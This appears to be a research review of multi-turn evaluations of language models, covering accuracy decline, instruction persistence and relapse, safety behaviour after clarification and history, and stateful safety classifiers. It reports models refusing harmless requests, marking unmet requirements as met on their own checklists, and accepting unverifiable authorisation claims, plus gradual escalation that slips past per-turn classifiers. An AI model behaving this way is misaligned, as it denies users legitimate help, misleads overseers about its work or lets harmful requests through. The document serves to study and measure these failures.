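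With the full history, accuracy was about 60% in the first five turns and about 10% after the twentieth. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy over the last 80 turns was 10% to 14%. Giving the models an up-to-date summary of the stock instead of the history raised that accuracy to 82% to 86%.

The summary came from a program that always had the right figures, whereas a summary that an assistant wrote for itself could contain mistakes. The program's summary also made the text much shorter, removed the assistant's wrong answers and kept track of the numbers for it, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes helped. It does show that these models keep track of changing numbers poorly when they have only a transcript.

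GPT-4o mini's replies showed little sign of its drop in accuracy from 61% to 8%. Its repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike in wording, and their logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1. A judge checking for fluency and contradictions could easily miss the failure.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They wanted to know whether models drift steadily away from a user's goal, and used GPT-4.1 as the standard for staying on course. At each turn *t*, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next words:

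*D*<sub>t</sub> = Σ *q*<sub>t</sub>(*y*) log(*q*<sub>t</sub>(*y*) / *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y*))

Here *q*<sub>t</sub>(*y*) is the tested model's probability for *y* and *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y*) is GPT-4.1's. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

In one test, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns while the user asked for a chattier style. In another, models played customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Divergence fluctuated around a stable level in both tests. Reminding the customer models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

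Dongre and colleagues explain the stable level by a force that pulls the model back when it strays. As evidence, they fitted a line relating each change in divergence to its current level:

*D*<sub>t+1</sub> − *D*<sub>t</sub> = *a* + *bD*<sub>t</sub> + noise

A negative *b* means that high values tend to be followed by falls. But *b* would also be about −1 if the divergence at each turn varied randomly around a fixed average, with no force acting on it. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimates were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. These estimates fit the claim that divergence does not build up, but they are not evidence of a force. In the rewriting test, the estimated level for this model rose from 14.8 without reminders to 15.7 with them.

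The two studies measured different things, so they do not really contradict each other. A model can diverge from GPT-4.1 by phrasing a right answer differently, or match it by making the same mistakes, so divergence is not the same as error. Eight turns are also too few to reveal a slow decline. Performance can also be stable but poor, as in the 100-turn conversations, where accuracy levelled off at about 10%.

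### Separate tests for ignoring context and being misled by it

An assistant can fail by ignoring something in the history, such as a customer's nut allergy, or by repeating its own earlier mistake, such as a wrong total. Comparing average scores with and without the whole history doesn't separate these failures. If adding the history makes 20 wrong answers in 100 right and 15 right answers wrong, the average improves by only 5 points, and the evaluator may conclude that the assistant hardly uses the history.

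Shortening the history can stop an assistant from repeating old mistakes, but it can also remove the mention of the user's allergy. Repeating the user's requirements may help an assistant that overlooks them, but in the recap condition this recovered only about half of the performance GPT-4o had lost, because the misleading replies were still in the history. An evaluator therefore needs to identify which failure is occurring, which they can do by changing one part of the conversation at a time.

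| What changes | What stays the same | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the right answer depends on | The last message | Ignoring context |
| Whether unnecessary turns come first | A last message that makes sense alone | Being distracted |
| Whether the assistant's earlier replies remain | Every message from the user | Being misled by its own replies |

In the last of these tests, the user's messages have to contain everything the assistant needs to answer. If the customer says "I'll have the second one" and the evaluator has deleted the assistant's list of pastries, a wrong order shows only that the assistant couldn't see the list.

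Each test also needs several answers to every version of the conversation, so the evaluator can tell the effect of an edit from random variation between answers.

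## Whether assistants follow instructions that last, change or are withdrawn

When a program can check whether a reply follows an instruction, such as a limit of 80 words, the evaluator only needs to know whether the instruction still applies. Several recent tests therefore script the user's instructions, record which ones apply at each turn and check the replies against that record. For instructions that code can't check, some of these tests use a judge model with a fixed list of yes-or-no questions.

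### The record of instructions in force

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) keeps two lists of instructions. After turn *t*, *A*<sub>t</sub> holds the instructions in force, and *R*<sub>t</sub> holds those the user has withdrawn or replaced. Amending an instruction moves the old version to *R*<sub>t</sub> and adds the new one to *A*<sub>t</sub>. If the user asks for an old instruction again, it moves back to *A*<sub>t</sub>.

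Suppose a café owner asks an assistant for one menu description per turn. At turn 1, the owner asks for every description to end with "Baked this morning." At turn 4, the owner changes the line to "Baked today." At turn 7, the owner writes "Leave out the closing line from now on." The table gives the verdicts on three croissant descriptions that differ only in their endings.

| Turns | In force | Withdrawn or replaced | Ends "Baked this morning." | Ends "Baked today." | No closing line |
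|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | "Baked this morning." | None | Compliant | Not compliant | Not compliant |
| 4 to 6 | "Baked today." | "Baked this morning." | Not compliant | Compliant | Not compliant |
| 7 onwards | No closing line | Both lines | Not compliant | Not compliant | Compliant |

The verdicts from turn 7 depend on the owner's wording. If the owner had written "You don't need the closing line any more", a description that kept it would arguably be acceptable, because the owner would have lifted the requirement without forbidding the line. A program that marks an error whenever a description still follows a withdrawn instruction would be too strict in that case.

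A reply can also match a withdrawn instruction by chance. Varshney and Yadav measured how often a model's ordinary replies satisfied each type of rule. They ignored any type of withdrawn rule that more than 10% of these replies satisfied, such as bans on a particular word, which about 95% satisfied. They also ignored matches where following the new version of a rule means following the old one, such as when a user tightens a limit from 100 words to 80.

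Some instructions apply to only one topic. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate list of instructions for each topic. A word limit for menu descriptions, for example, would not apply to an email to a supplier, but would apply again when the user returned to the menu.

### Forgetting live instructions and obeying withdrawn ones

An assistant can forget an instruction that is still in force or keep obeying one that the user has withdrawn. Varshney and Yadav measure these errors separately:

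persistence = share of the instructions in *A*<sub>t</sub> that the reply follows

relapse = share of the instructions in *R*<sub>t</sub> that the reply still follows

A perfect assistant has 100% persistence and 0% relapse. Either measure alone can give a poor assistant a high score, because an assistant that never drops an instruction, even after it is withdrawn, can reach 100% persistence, and one that ignores every formatting rule will have almost no relapse. Checks for forgetting alone are common. Examples include *MultiChallenge*'s instruction-retention items and the instruction-forgetting flaw in *RankJudge*.

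Varshney and Yadav tested small models on conversations of four to eight turns, with up to three formatting rules in force at once. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 300 conversations, some with types of rules that the training had not covered.

| Version of the model | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Trained on single messages with formatting rules | 84.7% | 16.4% |
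| Trained to write out the record before replying | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| Same, then trained to prefer replies without withdrawn rules | 83.4% | 9.4% |
| Original, given a correct list of the rules in force | 87.7% | 14.8% |
| Original, given the withdrawn rules as well, marked "do not follow" | 87.1% | 38.0% |

Training on single messages made the model better at following rules, but also more likely to follow rules the user had withdrawn. A test that measured only persistence would have shown only the improvement. The rise in relapse is small, and the confidence intervals for the trained and original models overlap, but relapse also rose from 11.0% to 14.8% on a second set of 240 conversations.

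The last stage of training used pairs of the model's own replies. In most pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule and the better one followed only the current rules. When the researchers instead used only pairs in which the worse reply broke a current rule, persistence and relapse both rose again. The training that reduced relapse also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a standard test of instructions in single messages, from 72.5% to 66.0%.

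These results cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rules about format, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. The second model, Qwen2.5 7B, already had a high relapse rate of 23.0%, and training it to keep a record did not raise that rate. Persistence and relapse may therefore not rise together in every model.

### Whether stronger models still obey withdrawn instructions

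Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, tested whether models stop following a programming instruction once it is withdrawn. Each script asked for a solution to a coding problem and for several extra, empty helper functions, then withdrew the request for one of them. A program checked whether the final code still defined that function. Qwen3-8B included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when the script had asked for two extra functions, 23.8% when it had asked for five and 40.3% for eight.

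With eight functions, the model has to leave out one and keep seven similar ones, so part of the increase may come from confusing similar instructions. The scripts contained only the user's messages and asked for code once, at the end, so the model could not have been copying its own earlier answers, as an assistant in a real conversation might. Waiting longer after the withdrawal did not detectably raise the error rate, which was already 23.3% at the turn where the user withdrew the request.

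Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, made no such errors in 600 and 594 attempts respectively, so their true error rates are probably below about 0.5%. But these results cover one simple kind of instruction, and newer models still make related mistakes on other tasks.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of Laban and colleagues' split tasks. In one example, a user is buying four bags, which should cost $300, and asks about buying two instead. The right answer becomes $150 if the user accepts the change and stays $300 if the user rejects it. Programs checked the final answers of eight models.

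| What happened partway through the conversation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.4% |
| The user asked two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| The user proposed a change and accepted it | 49.9% |
| The user proposed a change and rejected it | 47.4% |

More than half of the loss in accuracy after a rejected change also occurred when the user only asked two clarifying questions, so most of it may come from the extra turns. Rejected changes seem to be a particular problem for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Claude Sonnet 5. Luna's accuracy fell from 63% to 54% after a rejected change but only to 61% after clarifying questions, while Sonnet's fell from 61% to 58% after a rejected change and to 54% after clarifying questions.

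Chen and colleagues also looked at conversations that a model got right without a rejected change but wrong with one. The rejected detail appeared in 59.6% of these wrong answers. The confusion can occur even within a single message. When one message contained the whole task, the proposed change and its rejection, average accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 91.7% for the task alone.

Developers can try to prevent relapse with a reminder, but its wording matters. Zhu found that a one-sentence note recording the withdrawal reduced relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length made no detectable difference. A sentence saying what to do instead reduced it to 4.7%. In Varshney and Yadav's experiment, however, listing the withdrawn rules nearly tripled relapse. The two experiments used different models, tasks and notes, so the reason for the contrast is unclear. Rewriting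 the conversation as a single list of current instructions eliminated relapse in Zhu's test, but the checker could not read the format of 6.0% of the resulting code, compared with 0.2% without the list.

### Long conversations and several instructions at once

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep following instructions for 50 turns. They extracted 1,446 rules from real conversations, such as using no pronouns, and built 1,400 simulated conversations around them. A judge model checked every reply against each rule in force, so it did not have to work out from the conversation which rules applied.

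Accuracy on a single rule given at the start fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns, with an average fall of 26% across 11 models. The other conversations differed in how many rules applied and when the user introduced them.

| How the user gave the rules | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% |
| One rule at the start, two more added later | 63% |
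| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% |

The 63% figure overstates the effect of length, because the model has to follow one rule at the first turn but three at the last. But adding rules gradually seems to make them harder to follow. Once three rules were in force in both kinds of conversation, accuracy was lower where the user had added them one by one. When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level, then usually fell faster than before.

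The judge's errors also affect the scores. It wrongly reported a violation in 11.7% of replies written to follow a rule, including cases where it gave no usable verdict. If these errors were independent, an assistant that followed three rules perfectly would pass only about 69% of turns. Such errors could lower scores throughout a conversation, but they would explain the decline only if the judge made more of them on later turns.

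When a conversation became too long for a model, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest part, which could include the only statement of the rule. Some models may therefore not have received the first message by the end. Dropping text cannot explain the decline in the conversations with random changes, because the user had always stated the current rules within the previous 15 turns.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found that conversation length, between four and ten turns, had no detectable effect on whether models followed rules. They gave 14 models 1,245 conversations containing one to three rules that a program could check, and scored only the final reply. Models were as likely to follow a rule given in the opening message as one given just before the end. The number of rules mattered much more. On average, models followed every rule in 33.4% of conversations with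 one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.4% of conversations.

Replies followed between 33% and 40% of individual rules, however many there were, so each rule was about as hard to follow in a group as alone. But a conversation passed only if the reply followed all of its rules. If a model followed each rule independently 37.5% of the time, it would follow three together 5% of the time. The actual figure of 12.5% suggests that successes tend to occur together, perhaps because some topics or conversations are easier.

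ComplexIF stops at ten turns and SEQUOR continues to 50, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about length. Xu and colleagues note that results may differ in much longer conversations. The rules also differ. Models usually follow SEQUOR's rules at first, so their accuracy can drop a lot as the conversation continues. ComplexIF's rules can be as exacting as putting a keyword at a precise position in the reply, and models often fail to follow them even when the user has just stated them.

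The studies also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In ComplexIF, every model continues a conversation that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own replies, so if it breaks a rule once, that reply stays in its context as a bad example. This may matter even in short conversations. In Varshney and Yadav's test, where Llama 3.1 8B also continued from its own replies, persistence fell from 89% at the first turn to 65% at the eighth. None of these studies varied the conversation length, the rules and the earlier replies separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

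Jia and colleagues let a conversation continue until the model fails three turns in a row, assuming a real user would then give up. Programs check nine of their 12 groups of rules, and a judge model checks the other three. GPT-5, the best of ten models, lasted 19.3 turns on average and followed every instruction in 14.1 of them. After a failed turn, it succeeded on the next one only 29% of the time. The stopping rule lowers that figure, because any conversation it ends must finish with three failures. The rule also helps explain why many conversations had ended by turn 4, since a conversation stops at turn 3 if the model fails the first three turns.

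### Stating a rule while breaking it

An assistant may break a rule it still remembers. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tests this with DriftBench, a set of 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm requirements, such as limits on resources. A simulated user asks for a proposal and then presses the model to make it more novel, strengthen the design or add another component. After each of the first five turns, the model must also restate the requirements in a separate copy of the conversation, so the restatement can't influence its later work.

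The *knows-but-violates rate* is the share of these conversations in which the model restates the rules with at least 80% accuracy but makes a final proposal that doesn't fully meet them. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the proposals, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

The rates differ so much partly because proposals that stretch a requirement count the same as ones that plainly break it. With Opus as judge, 91.1% of the violations were in the mildest category. People who rated a sample of the proposals found a clear violation in 36.6% of those written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn. Their ratings support the finding that pressure makes violations more common, but the exact rates depend heavily on how strictly a judge defines a violation.

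The original brief stayed in view throughout, so repeating it does not require much memory. The model may also have broken a requirement before the user applied any pressure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell short in 42.1% of first proposals and 86.8% by the fifth turn. An evaluator should therefore compare later failure rates with the first-turn rate before attributing failures to the conversation.

Varshney and Yadav found a similar gap between recording the rules correctly and following them. After their model learned to write out the record, it got the whole record right in 92% of turns with familiar types of rule, but its replies still followed 25.8% of the withdrawn rules. When some unfamiliar types were included, it got the record right in only 51% of turns. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a model mentioned the relevant earlier fact while reasoning in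 18 of 24 attempts at three *MultiChallenge* items, but none of the attempts passed.

Asking an assistant to check its own work may not reveal unmet requirements. In 229 cases Kruthof examined, a judge concluded that a model's proposal did not meet a requirement on the model's own final checklist. The model marked the requirement as met in 223 of these cases and flagged none as broken. Having models restate the brief partway through helped some but not others. It reduced the knows-but-violates rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama.

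### What programs cannot check

A program can check an instruction only if someone has written it in a testable form. In one of Ye and colleagues' conversations, the user mentions that their couch is covered in cat hair and, dozens of turns later, asks for ten easy flowers for the home. A good answer leaves out lilies because they are toxic to cats, even though the user never gave a rule about flowers. A program could search the answer for "lilies", but a person would first have to make the connection to the cat. Programs score only one of the benchmark's six task types, and judge models score the rest.

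Tone is also difficult to check with code. ComplexIF has a second set of 1,471 tasks with requirements such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Judge models assess most of these requirements. Replacing one judge with another changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average but barely affected the ranking of models. Two judges gave the same verdict on at least 94% of requirements, but since about 90% pass, much of that agreement could be due to chance. These scores are therefore better for comparing models under the same judges than for estimating how often a model gets the tone right.

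Programs can also be too strict. Zhu's checker matched human judgments on all 713 code samples it could read, but it automatically failed another 49 with broken formatting, including some that people considered compliant.

These tests also largely avoid conflicts between instructions. Varshney and Yadav never apply two incompatible rules at once, Canaverde and colleagues filter out incompatible combinations, and Jia and colleagues allow only one rule from each group of mutually exclusive ones. This keeps the correct verdict clear, but it excludes cases where the assistant has to decide which instruction should take priority.

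DriftBench comes closer to such a conflict. If a brief sets a fixed budget and the user later says "Add one more component", the budget stays on record because the user hasn't withdrawn it. The assistant could look for a cheaper component, ask whether the budget can change, or explain that the addition won't fit. A program can add up the costs, but it can't determine which of these responses the user would want.

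## Whether assistants and safety classifiers revise what is acceptable as a conversation goes on

A user can withdraw a word limit but not a safety policy. What the user says can still change how the policy applies, since the same question may come from a scammer or a marketing student. Assistants therefore need to reconsider a request as they learn more about it, without believing everything they read.

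### Clarifying a request that looks harmful

Zheng and colleagues built CarryOnBench from 398 queries in CASE-Bench that look harmful. Each simulated user has a harmless purpose, adapted from the safe context that CASE-Bench gives for the query. The user first sends the query alone, then sends one to five more messages. A script sets the type of message at each step, and a language model writes the message to fit the conversation.

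| Group | Kind of message | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Justification | Explains the purpose without asking again |
| Clarification | Re-asking | Asks again and includes the purpose |
| Clarification | Change of angle | Asks a related question that serves the same purpose |
| Challenge | Pushback | Objects to the reply without adding information |
| Challenge | Rephrasing | Asks the same thing in other words |
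| No content | Delaying | Writes something like "Hmm, let me think" |
| No content | Acknowledgement | Writes something like "I see, okay" |

To measure how useful the replies were, the researchers had five models answer each query with the harmless purpose stated. They discarded harmful answers and used other models to turn the rest into a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply explains a certain law or recommends a certain kind of resource. A conversation's score is the share of the checklist that at least one of its replies covers:

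utility = items covered by any reply / all items on the checklist

A judge model checked each item separately. Two of the researchers agreed with each other on 78% of items in a sample, and with the judge on 72% and 79%, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

Each of 14 models took part in 5,970 conversations, two-thirds of which contained at least one clarification. The table compares four conditions.

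| What the model received | Utility, lowest to highest model | Average of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| The query alone (first reply) | 10.5% to 37.6% | 24% |
| The query and its purpose in one message | 25.1% to 72.1% | 53% |
| A conversation without clarification | 15.3% to 49.6% | 35% |
| A conversation with clarification | 37.0% to 75.2% | 60% |

Models gave more than twice as much of the useful information when they knew the purpose from the start, so a lack of subject knowledge was not the main limit on their first replies.

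For 13 of the 14 models, utility was higher after clarification than when the user stated the purpose at once. Zheng and colleagues conclude that context built up over a conversation can work better than explaining everything at the start. But the conversations with clarification were scored on the combined content of two to six replies, and the others on a single reply. After the first turn, a single reply in the conversations with clarification covered 31% to 33% of the checklist on average, while a single reply to a message that included the purpose covered 53%. Users who explain themselves at once may therefore get a fuller answer sooner.

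The two kinds of conversation had the same range of lengths, so comparing them is fairer. Clarification raised average utility from 35% to 60%, which accounts for about 25 of the 36 points gained since the first reply.

Replies covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the same model's average reply when the user gave a justification, and 14.9 points more when the user asked the question again. Challenges lowered coverage by 7.1 points without making the replies safer. Messages with no content, such as "I see, okay", lowered it by about 15 or 16 points. The researchers interpret this drop as models treating a hesitant user as suspicious, but a simpler explanation is that such messages don't ask for anything, so a short reply is appropriate.

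### Unsafe and redundant recovery

Zheng and colleagues call it *unsafe recovery* when a model becomes more useful after clarification but also gives disproportionately more harmful replies. A second judge model rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored at least 4. The share of harmful conversations rose from 7.9% at the first turn to 12.2% after clarification for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B, which had the highest utility after clarification.

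Much of the increase in Qwen3-Next's average harmfulness score may not be due to clarification. The score rose by 2.4 points in conversations with clarification and by 1.8 points in those without it. Scoring a conversation by its worst reply also makes longer conversations look more harmful.

The judge may also have scored replies without seeing the earlier conversation. Its published prompt has room for only one instruction and one reply, so it might rate an appropriate reply to a marketing student as harmful. Leaving out the user's purpose is defensible, since instructions for a scam are dangerous whatever the user has said about themselves. But the score then measures how dangerous the information is, rather than whether the assistant was right to provide it in that conversation.

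*Redundant recovery* is when a model seems to become more helpful but mostly repeats itself. The researchers measured it as the share of checklist items in a reply that earlier replies already covered. After clarification, GPT-5 mini had the highest utility of the five commercial models but also repeated itself the most. Its first reply covered more of the checklist than any other model's, so it had less left to add. Repetition can't raise a conversation's utility because each item counts only once, but a judge that scored each reply in isolation would reward the same information again.

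An initial refusal was a poor predictor of how safe the rest of the conversation would be. After clarification, average harmfulness ended between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model had first refused outright, helped a little or helped a lot. The same cautions about the judge apply here.

### Why a stated purpose is evidence and not proof

In CarryOnBench, every user who explains a harmless purpose is telling the truth. A model that believed everyone would therefore score well on utility, and only the harmfulness score could count against it. In real use, some people lie about why they are asking, and the assistant usually can't check.

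A statement should make a harmless purpose seem more likely only to the extent that honest users are more likely to make it than dishonest ones:

odds of a harmless purpose after the statement = odds before × *P*(statement | harmless) / *P*(statement | harmful)

Suppose 90% of people who ask a certain question have a harmless purpose, and 60% of that group mention a course, compared with 30% of the others. A mention of a course then raises the odds of a harmless purpose from 9:1 to 18:1, so the chance of a harmful purpose falls from 10% to about 5%. If both groups were equally likely to mention a course, the mention would not change the odds.

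Whether 5% is low enough depends on how much harm the answer could do if misused. It may be low enough to justify explaining how parody accounts work, but not to justify giving information that could help someone kill people. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat every refusal after a clarification as a failure to use context.

Believing users too readily is also a problem in current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

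### The same security request after different histories

An earlier refusal, unlike a clarification, gives the assistant no new information. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier replies affect an assistant anyway. Its benchmark, 3R-Bench, contains 150 real questions from a public computer security forum. Three experts agreed on which 50 were benign, which 50 were high-risk and which 50 were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether the person had permission. The screening process treated the phrase "my server" as a claim of permission, not as confirmed permission.

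The researchers gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50 ambiguous questions with no history and again after two scripted exchanges in which the user had asked the same question and the assistant had refused. They distinguished full help from partial help that left out the practical core of an answer, and separately recorded when a provider's own filter blocked the reply.

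| Outcome for ambiguous questions | No history | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| Partial help | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| Refusal, or a block by the provider | 5.8% | 10.3% |

Full help fell by 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 12.0 to 23.0), but refusals and blocks rose by only 4.5 points. A test that counted only refusals would have missed most of the change. Full help fell by a similar amount, from 93.0% to 74.3%, when the researchers repeated the test three times on a smaller set of questions and models. On benign questions, the models still gave full help 397 times out of 400 after the refusals.

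When the earlier replies had helped instead, full help on the ambiguous questions rose to 81.0%, above the rate with no history, but this increase did not recur in the smaller test. The effect of earlier refusals is better established, and it could partly explain why single replies in CarryOnBench were less useful when the user clarified their purpose late than when they gave it at once, since the model's cautious first reply stayed in the history.

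The experiment resembles a control in which an irrelevant detail changes, because the earlier refusals contain no information about the user's purpose or permission. The control is imperfect because someone who sends the same question three times without explanation may seem a little odd. Real users are also more likely to explain themselves after a refusal.

Yang and colleagues also tested longer conversations, in which the user discussed a task in stages and then asked for another version of the result. Across 75 questions, the share of fully helpful replies fell from 74.2% without the history to 57.2% with it, and it fell for six of the eight models. Some models seem to have taken the whole conversation into account. Of the 105 replies that changed from full help to refusal, 57 mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 14 of the 298 that remained fully helpful. But fully helpful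 replies to benign questions also fell, from 199 to 180 of 200, so some of the added caution was probably misplaced. The last message also differed from the original question, so the history may not explain the whole change.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, labelled all the replies. Three experts reviewed 200 of them without seeing the model's labels and, after discussion, agreed with the model on all of them. None of the 200 came from the longer conversations, so the labels there have been checked less.

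### Harmless scenarios that drop out of view

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studied models that refuse harmless requests because of alarming words. Its single-message test, XSB, has 340 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "strangle" a tangle of Christmas lights. The multi-turn version, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. In one scenario, a user learning German asks for translations of sentences, some of which would be alarming as standalone requests.

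The researchers tested four open models, all from 2024 or January 2025, and graded the replies by hand. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the safe single messages. In the scenarios, it fully complied with 70% of the first five prompts but 56% of all 20, which implies a rate of about 51% on the last 15. The weakest model, Qwen2-VL, fell from just under 40% on the first five prompts to 27% on all 20.

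Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to models losing track of context, but the test removed much of that context. The model received the scenario only with the first prompt. Each later input contained only the new prompt and up to four of the model's most recent replies. By the twentieth prompt, the input showed that the user was learning German only if those replies made it clear. If they did not, refusing an alarming sentence could be the right response to that input.

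The researchers also ran the prompts without the earlier replies. This generally lowered full compliance and made it more variable, so the earlier replies probably carried some useful information about the scenario. To test whether models lose track of a scenario in a long conversation, an evaluator would need to keep the opening message in the model's context throughout.

### Classifiers that read whole conversations

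Harm can also build up over turns that each look acceptable, as Guo, Xu and Ritter found in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026). A safety classifier that checks each exchange separately may therefore miss a conversation that is harmful as a whole.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) compared several classifiers that read more than one turn. Two were existing safety models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which read the full transcript. The researchers also built CRA-Net, a much smaller model that updates a risk score after every turn using measurements such as how far the topic has moved and whether refusals are becoming less common. They trained it only on artificial conversations.

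They then tested the classifiers on 750 harmful conversations, which they describe as human-written, and 222 ordinary chats that people shared online. Every conversation had three user messages. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Classifier | AUROC | Harmless chats flagged at the setting meant to catch 90% of harmful ones |
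|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 | 100% |
| CRA-Net, best version | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 | 100% |
| Largest shift in topic at any turn | 0.616 | 64.4% |

Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.996 on the artificial conversations, so success on artificial data did not guarantee success on this set.

The two figures for Qwen3Guard are inconsistent. A classifier that had to flag every harmless conversation to catch 90% of harmful ones could not have an AUROC above 0.95. Either one figure is wrong or the researchers chose an unsuitable threshold, so the results don't show how many false alarms Qwen3Guard would raise in use.

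CRA-Net's 15.3% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in a product where harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, there would be about 170 false alarms for every harmful conversation caught. The threshold is also hard to choose in advance. When the researchers set a threshold on artificial conversations and applied it to human-written ones, a slightly weaker version of CRA-Net flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations but caught only 20.7% of the harmful ones.

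Mishra and colleagues warn that a conversation's length can reveal its label. In CoSafe, the source of their harmful conversations, all 750 conversations with gradual escalation have three user messages and the other 1,050 have one, so counting messages separates the two groups perfectly. One of their methods, a weighted sum of simple risk signals, scored 0.9999 on the full collection but only 0.083 when they compared the same 750 conversations with ordinary chats of equal length. The method was responding largely to changes of topic, which were more common in the ordinary chats.

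Matching the lengths does not remove every such clue. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections and probably differ in subject and style, so a classifier might tell them apart without following how the conversation developed. Mishra and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard only on full transcripts. Running them on the last turn alone as well would show how much the earlier turns helped.

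### What Anthropic reports about its multi-turn tests

AI companies also run multi-turn safety tests and describe them in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports separately on single-message harmful requests, single-message benign requests, and multi-turn conversations. It also covers child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and election integrity.

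A model's single-message and multi-turn results can differ. According to the card's summary, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. It rarely refused benign requests on sensitive subjects. Adding the safety instructions Anthropic uses on its website improved its handling of harmful requests in both settings, so a score may depend on the product as well as the model.

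Summaries of Anthropic's cards indicate some of what its evaluators look for in a conversation. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic introduced multi-turn tests on election integrity and counted both failed and borderline replies. Opus 5 had fewer of each than Opus 4.8, but its replies in some harm-reduction conversations were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Counting borderline replies and checking how detailed replies are can reveal problems that a count of refusals would miss, as can the partial-help category in 3R-Bench.

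When an assistant raises concerns also matters. Anthropic reports in its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model raised concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did. A test that scored only the final reply would not distinguish an assistant that asked about a worrying purpose in the second turn from one that asked in the sixth, after giving most of the help.

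Anthropic had also updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for that card, to keep up with changes in how people misuse models. Such updates mean that scores from different cards can be compared only if Anthropic also runs the older models on the new tests. The summaries mostly describe multi-turn results in words, such as "comparable" or "in line with" an earlier model, which indicate the direction of a change but not how often a model still fails.

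## Tests of judge models with planted flaws and added context

Judge models produced many of the scores in the studies above, so their errors can distort the results. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, but people disagree and overlook things. Evaluators can instead use a *planted flaw*, an error they deliberately write into a known turn of a conversation, so they know the right verdict in advance.

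### Two conversations, one with a flaw

RankJudge, which Tang and colleagues released in May 2026, consists of pairs of conversations about the same document, such as a machine learning paper or a company's annual report. The assistant makes one mistake, in a single turn, in one conversation and none in the other. A judge reads both and has to name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three are right. With three turns per conversation and seven types of flaw, guessing at random would earn credit about once in 42 attempts.

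| Flaw | What the assistant does in the flawed turn | Pairs in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts something it correctly said earlier | 88 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks an instruction the user gave early on | 79 |
| Evasion | Sounds informative but avoids the main point | 108 |
| Disorganisation | Buries the answer among minor details | 30 |
| Fabrication | Makes up an answer that the document doesn't contain | 104 |
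| Missing clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means | 103 |
| Needless refusal | Claims not to know something that the document says | 140 |

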